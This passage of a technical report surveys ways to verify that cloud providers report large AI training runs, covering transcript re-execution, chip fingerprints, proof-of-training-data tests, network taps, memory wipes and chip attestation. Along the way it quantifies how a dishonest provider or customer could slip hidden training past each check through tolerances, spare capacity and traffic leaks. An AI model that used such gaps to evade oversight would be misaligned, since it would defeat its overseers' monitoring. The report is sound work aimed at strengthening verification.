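The hashes also help to date the job, because frequent hashes prove that each result existed by a certain time. Baker and colleagues suggest also making the results depend on a number that the verifier supplies, which proves that the computation happened after the verifier sent it. Without these limits on when the job ran, a customer could use one transcript to explain two jobs, or submit the record of a run that took place somewhere else. Baker and colleagues would also have the verifier check the transcripts for near-duplicates.

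Shavit proposes that the trusted cluster have no connection to the outside world, so that the customer's data and weights cannot leak. The verifier would receive only the outcome of the tests. The trusted cluster can be much smaller than the one used for the original training, because it repeats only a sample of that training and can run more slowly.

If the segments match, the verifier knows the model's size and how many tokens it processed, and can use these to calculate how much computation the training took. Scher and Thiergart think partial re-running could verify almost all properties of a training run, including the model's design and its data. The code still needs checking, because it could contain pointless calculations that make a job look larger than it was, or instructions that produce the expected weights without real training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring customers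 to submit training code in a standard layout, with separate functions for making predictions, calculating corrections and updating the weights. The verifier could then replace some of these functions with its own and check whether the results stay the same.

### Fingerprints that tie a model to particular chips

Re-execution can show that a transcript describes real training, but not that this training ran on the provider's chips. In Shavit's scheme, chips store hashes as fingerprints of the weights in their memory, and these hashes would link the training to the chips. Each hash covers only a *shard*, the part of the weights that one chip holds. Even a shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated training run would almost certainly not produce the same shard.

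The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Shavit considers a run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts a year. At an H100's full speed it would occupy 314 chips, or 0.314 per cent of a fleet of 100,000. Each chip stores a fingerprint about once every ten days, at random times, and inspectors look back over 30 days. The chance that a chip in the run stored at least one fingerprint in that time is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 0.298 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run, which gives:

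**inspections per year = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − 0.00298)**

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection. A 90 per cent chance requires the 771 inspections mentioned earlier, and a 99 per cent chance requires about 1,540. The length of the run hardly matters, because a shorter run needs more chips but gives inspectors less time to find them, and the two effects nearly cancel. Assuming that the chips run at full speed is cautious. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would occupy 785 chips, and about 310 inspections a year would be enough for a 90 per cent chance.

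These numbers understate the practical difficulties. The firmware has to find the weights, which each training program stores in a different part of the memory. Customers with small training jobs would need transcripts too, because the verifier can't tell from a single shard whether it belonged to a large run or a small one. That would be a heavy burden for a cloud with thousands of small customers. Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of fingerprinting as moderately feasible, within one to five years, and think it worth attempting even on existing chips. Until chips keep such logs, the verifier has to link transcripts to chips through billing records, dates and outside measurements.

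Shavit also left open how to prove that a transcript is the true one. A customer who has broken the rule knows the real transcript and might spend more on constructing a false one than the original run cost. The verifier's main advantage is that the customer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests. The verifier can keep some of them secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

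Another of Shavit's rules would help detect compute structuring by requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. This would expose a job that continued an earlier one. Legitimate fine-tuning doesn't start from random weights either, so the rule would need an exception for customers who attach the transcript of the earlier training. The transcript would also give the provider the model history that the strong claim requires. A customer who downloaded the model from another developer may not have a transcript, in which case the verifier could at most confirm that the starting weights match the published ones.

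### From proof-of-learning to proof of training data

Re-execution of segments goes back to *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks pairs of checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If *W* stands for the declared weights at the end of a segment and *W′* for the repeated ones, the segment passes when

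**‖W − W′‖ < ε**

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated by squaring the difference for each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The tolerance ε allows for small numerical differences. In 2022, other researchers showed that it took little effort to make false proofs that passed the original checks.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a *proof of training data* meant to withstand the attacks known by then. The proof must establish exactly which data produced the model. It must also hold against a cheat willing to use more computation than honest training would take, whereas proof-of-learning was designed against one who wanted to use less. The method combines four kinds of test.

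| Test | What the verifier does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Derives the random seed from a hash of the data, then checks the starting weights and the data order | Data that the customer chose or changed afterwards |
| Memorisation | Compares the model's errors on a sample of each segment's data with its errors on new data | Invented checkpoints, records of two runs joined together, and data left out |
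| Weight change | Compares the distances between neighbouring checkpoints | Joined records and large additions of undeclared data |
| Re-execution | Repeats suspicious segments | Most deviations in those segments, at a much higher cost |

The seed test works because changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, so a customer can't design data to fit weights that already exist.

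The memorisation test works because a model that has just trained on a text predicts it slightly better than similar texts it has not seen, and this advantage then fades. The data from each segment should therefore show the strongest effect at the checkpoint that follows it. The verifier only has to run the model on a small sample of the data, which takes little enough computation to do for every segment. Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a sample of 1 per cent, their new tests use 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

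The main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and one billion parameters. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weakened towards the end of training. The tests exposed records that had been joined together, and could tell honest segments from those with as little as 5 per cent of the data left out.

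Undeclared additions to the training data were harder to find, because the verifier can't test whether a model memorised data the verifier doesn't have. Adding 50 per cent more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5 per cent of a different kind, produced a suspicious jump in the weights. If the customer added data throughout the run, no segment would stand out, but re-executing a few segments should expose the addition.

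Choi and colleagues admit that their tests miss modest additions of training data in a small number of segments, which could be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. This gap matters much less for a reporting rule, because a small addition hardly changes the total computation. Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap, because its training data don't exist when the run starts and so the customer can't derive the seed from them. Deriving a new seed from each large batch of data might work if the customer has the whole batch before training on it. The verifier would also have to re-execute inference to check how the model generated its trial answers.

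The evidence also comes from very small models. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and don't claim that the tests would defeat every attack.

*SciCheck* (2026), a more recent framework for checking training in scientific work, keeps the same basic structure. Researchers post their data, model design and procedure before they begin, and commit to their checkpoints. A verifier then reruns some segments of the training and checks that the results match within a tolerance. The verifier also checks the sequence of checkpoints for anomalies, because honest runs that start from different random weights end in different but equally valid models. A cloud customer who commits to a random seed removes that source of variation, but differences between chips remain.

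### Why an honest repetition gives different numbers

Computers round after almost every operation on fractions, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

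A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of chip combine the parts in different orders, so their results can differ. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of such differences. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. Chips from different manufacturers generate different random numbers from the same seed. In a cluster, the order in which chips add up each other's corrections to the model also matters.

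Most of this variation is predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models repeatedly on the same type of GPU with the same software, settings and number of inputs processed together. The results matched to the last bit, except where the software used routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. A major update of the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. The experiments covered only inference, but they suggest that a training transcript should record the type of chip, the software versions and how the job was divided among the chips.

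In training, small differences accumulate because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this makes hashes useless for comparing the results. Two honest runs of the same job produce different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the declaration was false. Hashes still work for steps that give the same result every time, such as preparing the data. For training, either the verifier has to accept a margin of error or the customer has to use software that removes the differences.

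### What a tolerance lets through

A tolerance that is too tight rejects honest customers, and one that is too loose lets a dishonest customer alter the training. The problem grows with the length of the segment, since honest repetitions drift further apart over more steps. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the error with the distance the weights moved during the segment:

**relative error = distance between declared and repeated weights / average distance moved**

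The denominator is the average of the distances that the declared and the repeated training moved from the same starting checkpoint.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a simple limit on the distance between weights by trying to change a model's answers to 100 chosen examples while keeping its weights within the limit. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. Qwen3-4B is a language model with four billion parameters, BERT-large classifies text and ResNet-152 classifies images.

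| Training steps per segment | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Short segments would reduce the problem but require more storage. Each checkpoint has to include both the weights and the running averages that the training program uses to size its adjustments. At an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters needs 7 terabytes per checkpoint. Saving one every hour for 100 days would take about 17 petabytes.

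OVIG compares the corrections the training program calculates, rather than the weights. Su and colleagues first ran the declared training honestly on different GPUs and measured how far these corrections differed. They set a limit for the whole pattern of differences, so that averaging couldn't hide a large deviation in a few weights. None of their attempts to change the chosen answers succeeded within this limit, even with 2,000 steps per segment.

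Another of their experiments is more relevant to a reporting rule. In it, the provider skipped a tenth of the data in each training step, which would save about a tenth of the computation. On a declared run of 10^26 FLOP, that would free 10^25 FLOP for something else. OVIG detected this in every altered segment, and in one-step segments the deviations were more than a thousand times the limit. Hiding a large amount of missing computation within a tolerance seems much harder than hiding a small change in a model's behaviour.

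OVIG added 14.3 per cent to the computation with five verifiers and 5 per cent of the segments checked, not counting the work of setting the limit. This estimate is for fine-tuning a single 25-million-parameter component of Qwen3-4B, so it may not hold for training a large model from scratch. Su and colleagues also warn that a limit may no longer be valid after the model, software or hardware changes substantially. A cloud provider with many customers would have to set and maintain many limits.

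### What exact repetition costs

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the tolerance. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with software that fixes the order of every sum. The company published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can repeat a training step on another type of GPU, or on an ordinary processor, and get exactly the same bits, so one wrong bit is enough to show that a step doesn't match the declaration.

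The software also gives the same results however many chips are used, so a single machine can repeat the whole cluster's work by doing each chip's share in turn and adding up the corrections in the same order. This is useful because a trusted cluster would normally be much smaller than the original. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a step.

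The drawback is that all the training becomes slower, not just the part that the verifier repeats. On 48 H100s, Open-1B's software achieved a utilisation of about 5 per cent, while an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard training framework, achieved 27 per cent. Donaghy and colleagues summarise this as a fivefold slowdown. That may be an underestimate, because slow connections between the machines reduced PyTorch's speed. On a single machine with eight chips, the slowdown was 6.8-fold. These figures also exclude the time taken to hash every step. With hashing, the slowdown on 48 chips was 6.7-fold, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the time that hashing adds.

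If training a large model reached only 5 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 560 million H100-hours, compared with 69 million at 40 per cent. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from $140 million to $1.1 billion. Few developers would accept that increase to satisfy a reporting rule. Training Open-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 1/2,600 of the EU's threshold. Gensyn's library for the reproducible operations is also proprietary, so a rival state would probably want to inspect it before relying on it.

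Options with less overhead offer a weaker guarantee. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 per cent in speed for Thinking Machines Lab's routines, which give the same results regardless of how many inputs a chip processes together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for a similar library used with its V4 models. If a verifier's trusted cluster contains the same type of chip as the provider's, the results don't need to match across manufacturers. The verifier would still need software that gives the same result on a small cluster as on a large one, or would have to allow for the difference.

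### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

*Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) applies the same formula to catching a contractor who cheats on some of its tasks. Suppose a cloud provider claims that declared training used all its capacity for 90 days, in segments of equal size, but a hidden run replaced some of those segments.

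| Share of false segments | Hidden run that would need this share | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10^26 FLOP on a fleet of 100,000 H100s | 12 |
| 3.2% | 10^25 FLOP on 100,000, or 10^26 on a million | 142 |
| 0.32% | 10^25 FLOP on a million | 1,437 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the total number of segments. If each segment takes 10,000 chip-hours, the fleet of 100,000 H100s completes 21,600 segments in the 90 days. Repeating 142 of them takes 1.42 million chip-hours, or 0.7 per cent of the total. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s with the same utilisation would need 59 days to do this, or ten days if the segments were a sixth as long.

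The formula assumes that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check succeeds only half the time, 142 checks give a 90 per cent chance of detection instead of 99. If the customer has a method that reliably defeats the test, false segments will pass no matter how many the verifier reruns. Varied and secret tests therefore add more security than a larger sample of the same test.

Random sampling also assumes that the share of false segments reflects the amount of hidden training. A transcript that joins the records of two runs may contain only one false segment, yet omit all the earlier training of the final model. If there are 1,000 segments, a random sample of 142 has a 14 per cent chance of including the false one. The memorisation and weight-change tests help here because it is practical for the verifier to apply them to every segment.

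The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. In one set of OVIG's tests, honest training exceeded the original limit in up to 0.5 per cent of cases. At that rate, 142 checks would have a 51 per cent chance of rejecting at least one honest segment. Su and colleagues widened the limit for their attack tests and saw no false rejections. A verifier could also repeat a failed segment on other chips before accusing anyone. Missing data need a stricter rule, because a customer could otherwise claim to have lost the checkpoints for every segment that would fail.

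The verifier can sample only from the segments that customers declare. Even if true transcripts explained 90 per cent of a quarter's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s, the remaining 10 per cent could include three training runs at the EU's threshold. Shavit likewise notes that a company could publish hashed transcripts of its large runs and still have trained other models that it didn't disclose. Under his proposal, inspectors could detect such a model by finding a fingerprint with no matching transcript, but only on chips whose firmware records fingerprints.

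## Checking that declared non-training work was what it was said to be

A provider has to account for the chip-hours used by an unreported training run somewhere. If the verifier checks all the declared training, the run must be recorded under another label. Suppose the provider with 100,000 H100s says that 60 per cent of its chips ran chatbots last quarter, 20 per cent were off, 15 per cent trained models and 5 per cent ran scientific simulations. Perfect evidence about the training would cover only 15 per cent of the chip-hours. The chips listed under chatbots could have done about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of training at 40 per cent utilisation. Even those listed under simulations could have done 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Power meters can confirm that chips were off, but the verifier needs separate evidence for the chatbots and simulations.

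### Repeating a sample of requests

Inference is easier to sample than training because each request is small. A chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, the model, the random numbers used to choose words, and how the chips rounded their calculations. If the verifier has a record of the requests, it can pick some at random, repeat them on trusted chips with the declared model, and compare the answers.

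A request of 2,000 tokens to a model with 500 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or five seconds on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. Rerunning 3,000 such requests would take about four chip-hours, compared with 10,000 for a single training segment in the last section's example. If all 3,000 match, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the recorded requests were false, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The verifier should give long requests a proportionally higher chance of selection, because a few of them can use as much computation as thousands of short ones.

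This check also helps detect reinforcement learning, which a classifier can easily mistake for a chatbot service. The model that generates the trial answers changes throughout the run. If the customer has declared one fixed model and given the verifier a hash of its weights, the answers should stop matching that model's output soon after the first updates.

Rounding differences complicate the comparison here too. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and consider all of them solvable. For example, the customer can record the random seeds. In some models with many "experts", the choice of expert depends partly on which other requests are in the same batch, so the verifier has to repeat the whole batch. Converting the weights to integers makes the order of additions irrelevant, because sums of integers need no rounding.

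Cankaya would keep ordinary floating-point numbers. The operator would avoid the routines that gave varying results in Cankaya's earlier experiments. It would also record the same technical details as in a training transcript, plus the batch size, the only detail that changes while the service is running. Cankaya has written software that imitates the order of additions on the original chips, so the verifier doesn't need the same type of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated the software on Qwen3-4B, but it is a proof of concept, and its speed could limit how many requests a verifier can repeat.

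Other methods accept small differences and use statistics to judge whether the declared model could have produced the answer. One of these, DiFR, processes the prompt and the recorded answer together, as in prefill, which is much faster than generating the answer again. According to Cankaya, DiFR can detect when an operator has stored the model's weights at a different precision.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes have an error rate of about 1 per cent even when nothing suspicious has happened. An operator could therefore produce 1 per cent of its answers with an undeclared model without raising suspicion. For the example provider's chatbots, that is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of capacity per quarter, nearly twice the floor in the strong claim. Repeating the computations exactly would remove most of this margin, but the provider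 would have to persuade its customers to keep the necessary records.

A commercial system called Verde already checks inference for a different purpose. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes how customers can use it to check that an outside company has trained or run their models correctly. These customers need to know only that they received the right result, not what else the company's chips were doing. Cankaya reports that Verde produced identical outputs on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers, which are slower to process than the shorter formats that providers normally use.

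### Making a record that the provider can't rewrite

If the provider writes the log of requests, it can invent requests and use a few chips to produce perfect answers to them. Cankaya's design therefore takes the record from the network cables using *network taps*, which copy traffic without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 in Frankfurt to record and time the traffic on its trading network.

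The design is for rival states and works in five steps:

1. The provider divides its inference chips into closed groups, or pods, of a few hundred chips. Each pod can communicate with the outside only through tapped cables.
2. The tap hashes all the traffic without interpreting it. Both sides receive the hashes, and the provider recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
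3. The provider stores the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which requests and files.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The provider must load the matching data into a separate checking cluster, which stands in the provider's building but has no open connection to the outside.
5. The checking cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the work and releases only a short verdict.

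Missing data, or data that don't match their hash, count as a failed check. If rerunning the work gives a different answer from the recorded one, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya wants them to agree on the procedure beforehand. Otherwise a cheat could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, or a technical fault could end the agreement.

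The provider and the verifier never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya considers this essential because nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The checking cluster contains at least three computers, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same data, and the cluster releases a verdict only if they agree.

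Each party can still use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A small, simple device gives the AI chip the prompt but not the recorded answer, then compares the chip's result with that answer. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer. Both sides have to trust a few optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres, but these contain no logic and an inspector can examine them under a microscope.

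The text alone would need little storage. The essay on slowing AI training estimates that a rack with the computing power of 100 H100s receives about 20 kilobytes of text a second, so a thousand such racks would receive about 160 terabytes in a quarter. But the taps also record file transfers, maintenance connections and everything else that passes through the cables. To estimate the cost of taps at the boundary, Cankaya assumes that total traffic is at most a hundred times the expected chatbot traffic, which would be about 16 petabytes a quarter for these racks. Nobody has published a breakdown of an AI data centre's traffic.

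Training needs a different arrangement because a large run doesn't fit in one pod. The provider would have to enclose the whole training cluster or tap the much faster connections inside it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to its total cost. The taps would probably record random samples, since there is too much traffic to record in full.

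The system overview is a working draft in which Cankaya asks specialists to look for mistakes. The design depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from adding a cable that bypasses the taps. It also needs a device that removes hidden signals from network packets. Researchers have built one from a reprogrammable switch, but nobody has yet made the fixed-circuit version that a treaty would probably require.

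A regulator that distrusts only the customers could use a much simpler system, because the provider's network equipment could record the hashes. But the customer normally holds both the model and the keys to its encrypted traffic, so the provider's rental contract would have to require the customer to cooperate. The checks are simplest if the chips may run only a short list of approved models, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists as an option. A public cloud would instead need access to hundreds of customers' own models.

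### Why correct answers aren't enough

Correct answers prove that the provider did the declared work, but the same chips may also have done other work. If a chip serves a chatbot for half of every hour and trains a model for the other half, every sampled request will match. A larger sample doesn't help, because the undeclared work isn't in the record.

Taps at the boundary of each pod provide some evidence about the rest. If the declared work explains all the outgoing traffic, the results of any other work must still be inside the pod. Cankaya and colleagues aim to show this with their tap design, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists the absence of unreported training runs among the claims that captured traffic could support.

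Closed pods already strongly limit reportable runs. A pod of 300 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year, so it would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A faster run would have to use several pods and exchange updates between them.

The essay suggests limiting each rack's traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, about five times what text services need. Even in the comparatively small Covenant-72B run, each site sent roughly 7 terabytes of updates, which would take more than two years at that limit. But better compression could reduce the traffic further. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication because so much of it is inference, and the essay concludes that traffic limits alone might hardly slow it.

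It therefore proposes three stricter limits, and argues that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current methods:

- Declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation.
- The verifier has the memory of the servers erased every few minutes.
- Less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing traffic can carry undeclared data.

These figures come from an analysis of how to slow AI development under an international agreement, in which a state might keep about 5 per cent of its chips in secret data centres. Checking a provider's claim about unreported runs requires different figures, which depend on the size of its fleet. The table applies the limits to the two providers from the section on counting chips, with one memory wipe a day instead of one every few minutes. It assumes racks of 100 H100s, each sending at most 100 kilobytes a second, and a finished one-terabyte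 model with 500 billion parameters.

| Limit | What remains possible with 100,000 chips | With 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of computation explained | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained per quarter | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Complete memory wipe once a day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP between wipes | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% of outgoing traffic unexplained | The model leaves in 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.01% of outgoing traffic unexplained | The model leaves in 3.2 years | 4 months |

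#### Spare time

To estimate how much chip time the declared work took, the verifier reruns a sample of requests, measures the chip time they need and scales this up to the full number of requests. If the declared work explains 95 per cent of a provider's computation, the remaining 5 per cent is still enough for a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even at the smaller provider. That provider would have to explain about 97 per cent of its computation to rule out such a run within a quarter, and more than 99 per cent to rule one out over a year.

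An honest provider would struggle to reach 95 per cent. Chatbots need enough chips for their busiest hours, and many of those chips are lightly used at night. If demand averages 70 per cent of its peak, the 60,000 chatbot chips have enough spare capacity for 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a quarter. The provider could turn some chips off at night or give them other work that the verifier can check. Otherwise, it needs separate evidence that they were idle.

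The verifier also has to know how efficiently the provider served the requests. Processing many requests together takes less time per request, so a provider that understates its batch size can hide spare chip time. Cankaya suggests checking the batch size through the exact rounding pattern in the outputs, since batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects rounding. Other groups were working on this kind of accounting but had not published their results when Cankaya wrote the draft.

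Chip time is a better measure than FLOP for this purpose. A chip that spends every second decoding a chatbot's answers may reach only 10 per cent of its peak FLOP rate because it is waiting for memory. Adding a large training job would slow the answers down, since both would compete for memory access, even though the chip would seem to have enough spare capacity when measured in FLOP.

#### Spare memory

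A training program has to keep its weights somewhere, so a *memory wipe* fills all of a server's memory with random data and checks that the data is still there. It works like the timing test that Monfared and colleagues ran on an H100, but covers the whole server. A server that has kept anything else in memory must fetch or recalculate the missing random data, which delays its replies. According to Cankaya, reading from a server's own memory takes 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, compared with one or two microseconds for data from another server. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can reliably measure this difference.

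The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing wipes on H200s. Its *Memory Wipes* reports that wiping a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, takes about 24 hours because disks are slow to write. It estimates that wiping one of the system's compute trays without the disks and other permanent storage would take about 43 minutes.

Wiping memory every few minutes therefore looks impossible with this method. For a reporting rule, the smaller provider could manage with one wipe a day, because its whole fleet can do only about a third of 10^25 FLOP between wipes. At 43 minutes each, the wipes would take up 3 per cent of the chips' time. The larger provider would need a wipe about every seven hours, which would take up roughly 10 per cent of its chips' time.

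These figures assume that no weights survive a wipe. For that to hold, the provider would have to remove the disks or accept the 24-hour version, and the verifier would have to prevent data from surviving on connected servers that are wiped later. According to the essay, a single gigabyte is about 0.005 per cent of the memory in a rack of 100 newer chips. If a thousand racks each kept a gigabyte, together they could hold the whole one-terabyte model from the table. The racks would still need to exchange the pieces to continue training it, so wipes work best together with limits on traffic.

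#### Outgoing traffic

At the 1 per cent error of current prototypes, the smaller provider could send the finished model out of its servers in less than two weeks. Reducing the error to 0.01 per cent would make this impractical for the smaller provider, but the larger one has ten times as many racks and could still do it in four months.

Data could also leave through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya recommends limiting such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second instead of trying to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years.

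However, limits on outgoing traffic are a weak way to enforce a reporting rule, because a training run becomes reportable when it passes the threshold, even if the model never leaves the building. These limits make an unreported run much less useful, but only the limits on time, memory, and traffic between pods restrict the training itself.

None of the prototypes discussed in the essay met any of the three limits. A later note in the essay is more optimistic. According to the note, researchers will probably build prototypes of some of the measures within months, and checks on memory and repeated outputs are the most workable.

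### Climate models and other large jobs outside AI

Simulations are a small part of the work on most AI clouds, but the verifier can't exempt them all from checks. The example provider uses 5 per cent of its capacity for simulations, which is enough to complete a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in one quarter. To keep the exempt chips below that total over a year, the verifier would have to exempt fewer than 800 of the provider's 100,000 H100s, but the climate simulation in the section on classification used 2,000.

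Baker and colleagues offer only a few options for such jobs. The customer could run the simulation on ordinary processors, so that it would not use AI chips that have to be accounted for. This seems the simplest solution if the customer can accept the slower speed, since many climate models were written for ordinary processors. The customer could also replace the simulation with a neural network, so that the verifier can apply the checks for AI work. That may be reasonable for a weather forecast, but a researcher who wants to study the physics would not get the simulation they need.

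If the job has to stay on AI chips, the verifier could repeat parts of it. Simulations regularly save their state so that they can restart after a crash, and the verifier could use these files like training checkpoints. For the 2,000-chip job, repeating one hour takes 2,000 chip-hours. Weather simulations greatly amplify small rounding differences, so the verifier would have to either repeat the calculation exactly or check very short segments. Baker and colleagues suggest developing a method like proof-of-learning for non-AI work, but don't describe one in detail.

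The verifier could instead examine the program's code, how data move between the chips, or the design of the cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes AI-assisted code review that reveals only whether the code breaks a rule. A similar tool could report whether a program is a simulation without showing the customer's code to an inspector. The verifier would still need evidence that the chips ran the reviewed code and nothing else. Recording a hash of the code before the job and rerunning a few of the job's segments would provide some of that evidence.

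Public research is easier to check because the scientists can often show the verifier their code, data and results. For confidential work, such as oil exploration or engine design, interviews may help. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check the declarations about their own work. A climate scientist would probably notice if the provider had declared 2,000 chips for a simulation that ran on 200.

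## Evidence signed by chips and cryptographic proofs

Re-execution needs a cluster both sides trust, and classifiers can mistake one kind of job for another. A chip could instead sign a statement about the software it runs, or a customer could supply a mathematical proof that a computation was correct. Either would let the verifier confirm something about a job without seeing its code, data or weights. Cloud companies already use signed statements to protect secrets, though not to count computation. Proofs became much faster in November 2026, but only for inference.

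### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment shields the programs and data in one part of a processor from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. *Attestation* is the signed statement with which the processor identifies itself and its software. It works as follows:

1. During production, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the chip can produce one.
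2. When the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before starting it. A protected register stores these hashes, called *measurements*, and software that loads later can't rewrite them.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the provider can't reply with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the random number and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurements with a list of approved software.

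The hashes would reveal any modified version, but they only identify a program. Someone still has to examine the program to find out what it does.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives two examples of a company checking whether a machine is safe enough to receive a secret. In Google's Private AI Compute, a server receives its credentials only if its measurements match Google's reference values. In a similar scheme that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs sketched in June 2025, a key server releases keys only to machines that started the expected software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such tools as a way to protect model weights and users' data. A verifier checking for unreported training, however, needs to know what the machine did after it received the secret.

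### What current GPUs can attest

*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips have the necessary features. The report from a data-centre GPU such as the H100 covers the chip's identity, its firmware and whether its protected mode is on. The server's main processor can add measurements of the operating system and any programs in the image the machine started from. Together, these can show that a genuine H100 with approved firmware was in a machine that started known software.

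Signed measurements of software don't show the **purpose of the job**. Developers often use the same general software, such as PyTorch, for training and inference, and its hash is the same in both cases. The settings and data that determine which one the job does usually arrive after the machine has started. A customer could put the whole training program into the measured image, but the verifier would then need to know what that program does.

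The reports also do not show the **total computation** a chip has performed, because each describes a machine at one moment. An H100 could produce two identical reports a month apart whether it did nothing in between or ran at 40 per cent utilisation and performed 10^21 FLOP.

A training run near a legal threshold needs hundreds or thousands of chips, so the verifier would also have to establish that all their reports belong to the same job. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues) noted that the protected mode of GPUs did not yet support jobs on several chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

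Finally, attestation provides no evidence about **chips that never report**. The verifier can query only the chips it knows about, and a provider could keep an unregistered rack off the network that carries the queries. Valid reports from every registered chip therefore cover all of the provider's chips only if the register is complete.

A provider could get more evidence from existing chips by running an approved monitoring program on every server. Attestation would show that the program was running, and the program would record the jobs and their chip-hours. This could satisfy a regulator that mainly distrusts customers, although customers who rent whole machines and install their own operating system would have to accept the monitor. The evidence is much less convincing if the regulator suspects the provider, because the provider has physical access to the chips.

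### Receipts with a running count

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the AI chip's internal state. Each guarantee processor would have its own signing key and could exchange signed messages with those in other enclosures. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it.

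This arrangement could follow a computation from beginning to end, which today's attestation cannot do. The guarantee processor would attach a signed *receipt* to each intermediate result, such as a checkpoint. The receipt would contain hashes of the inputs and the result, and a count of all the operations that went into the result. When another chip continues from that checkpoint, its guarantee processor would read the old count and add the new operations to it.

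The table shows a training run that a customer has split into three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

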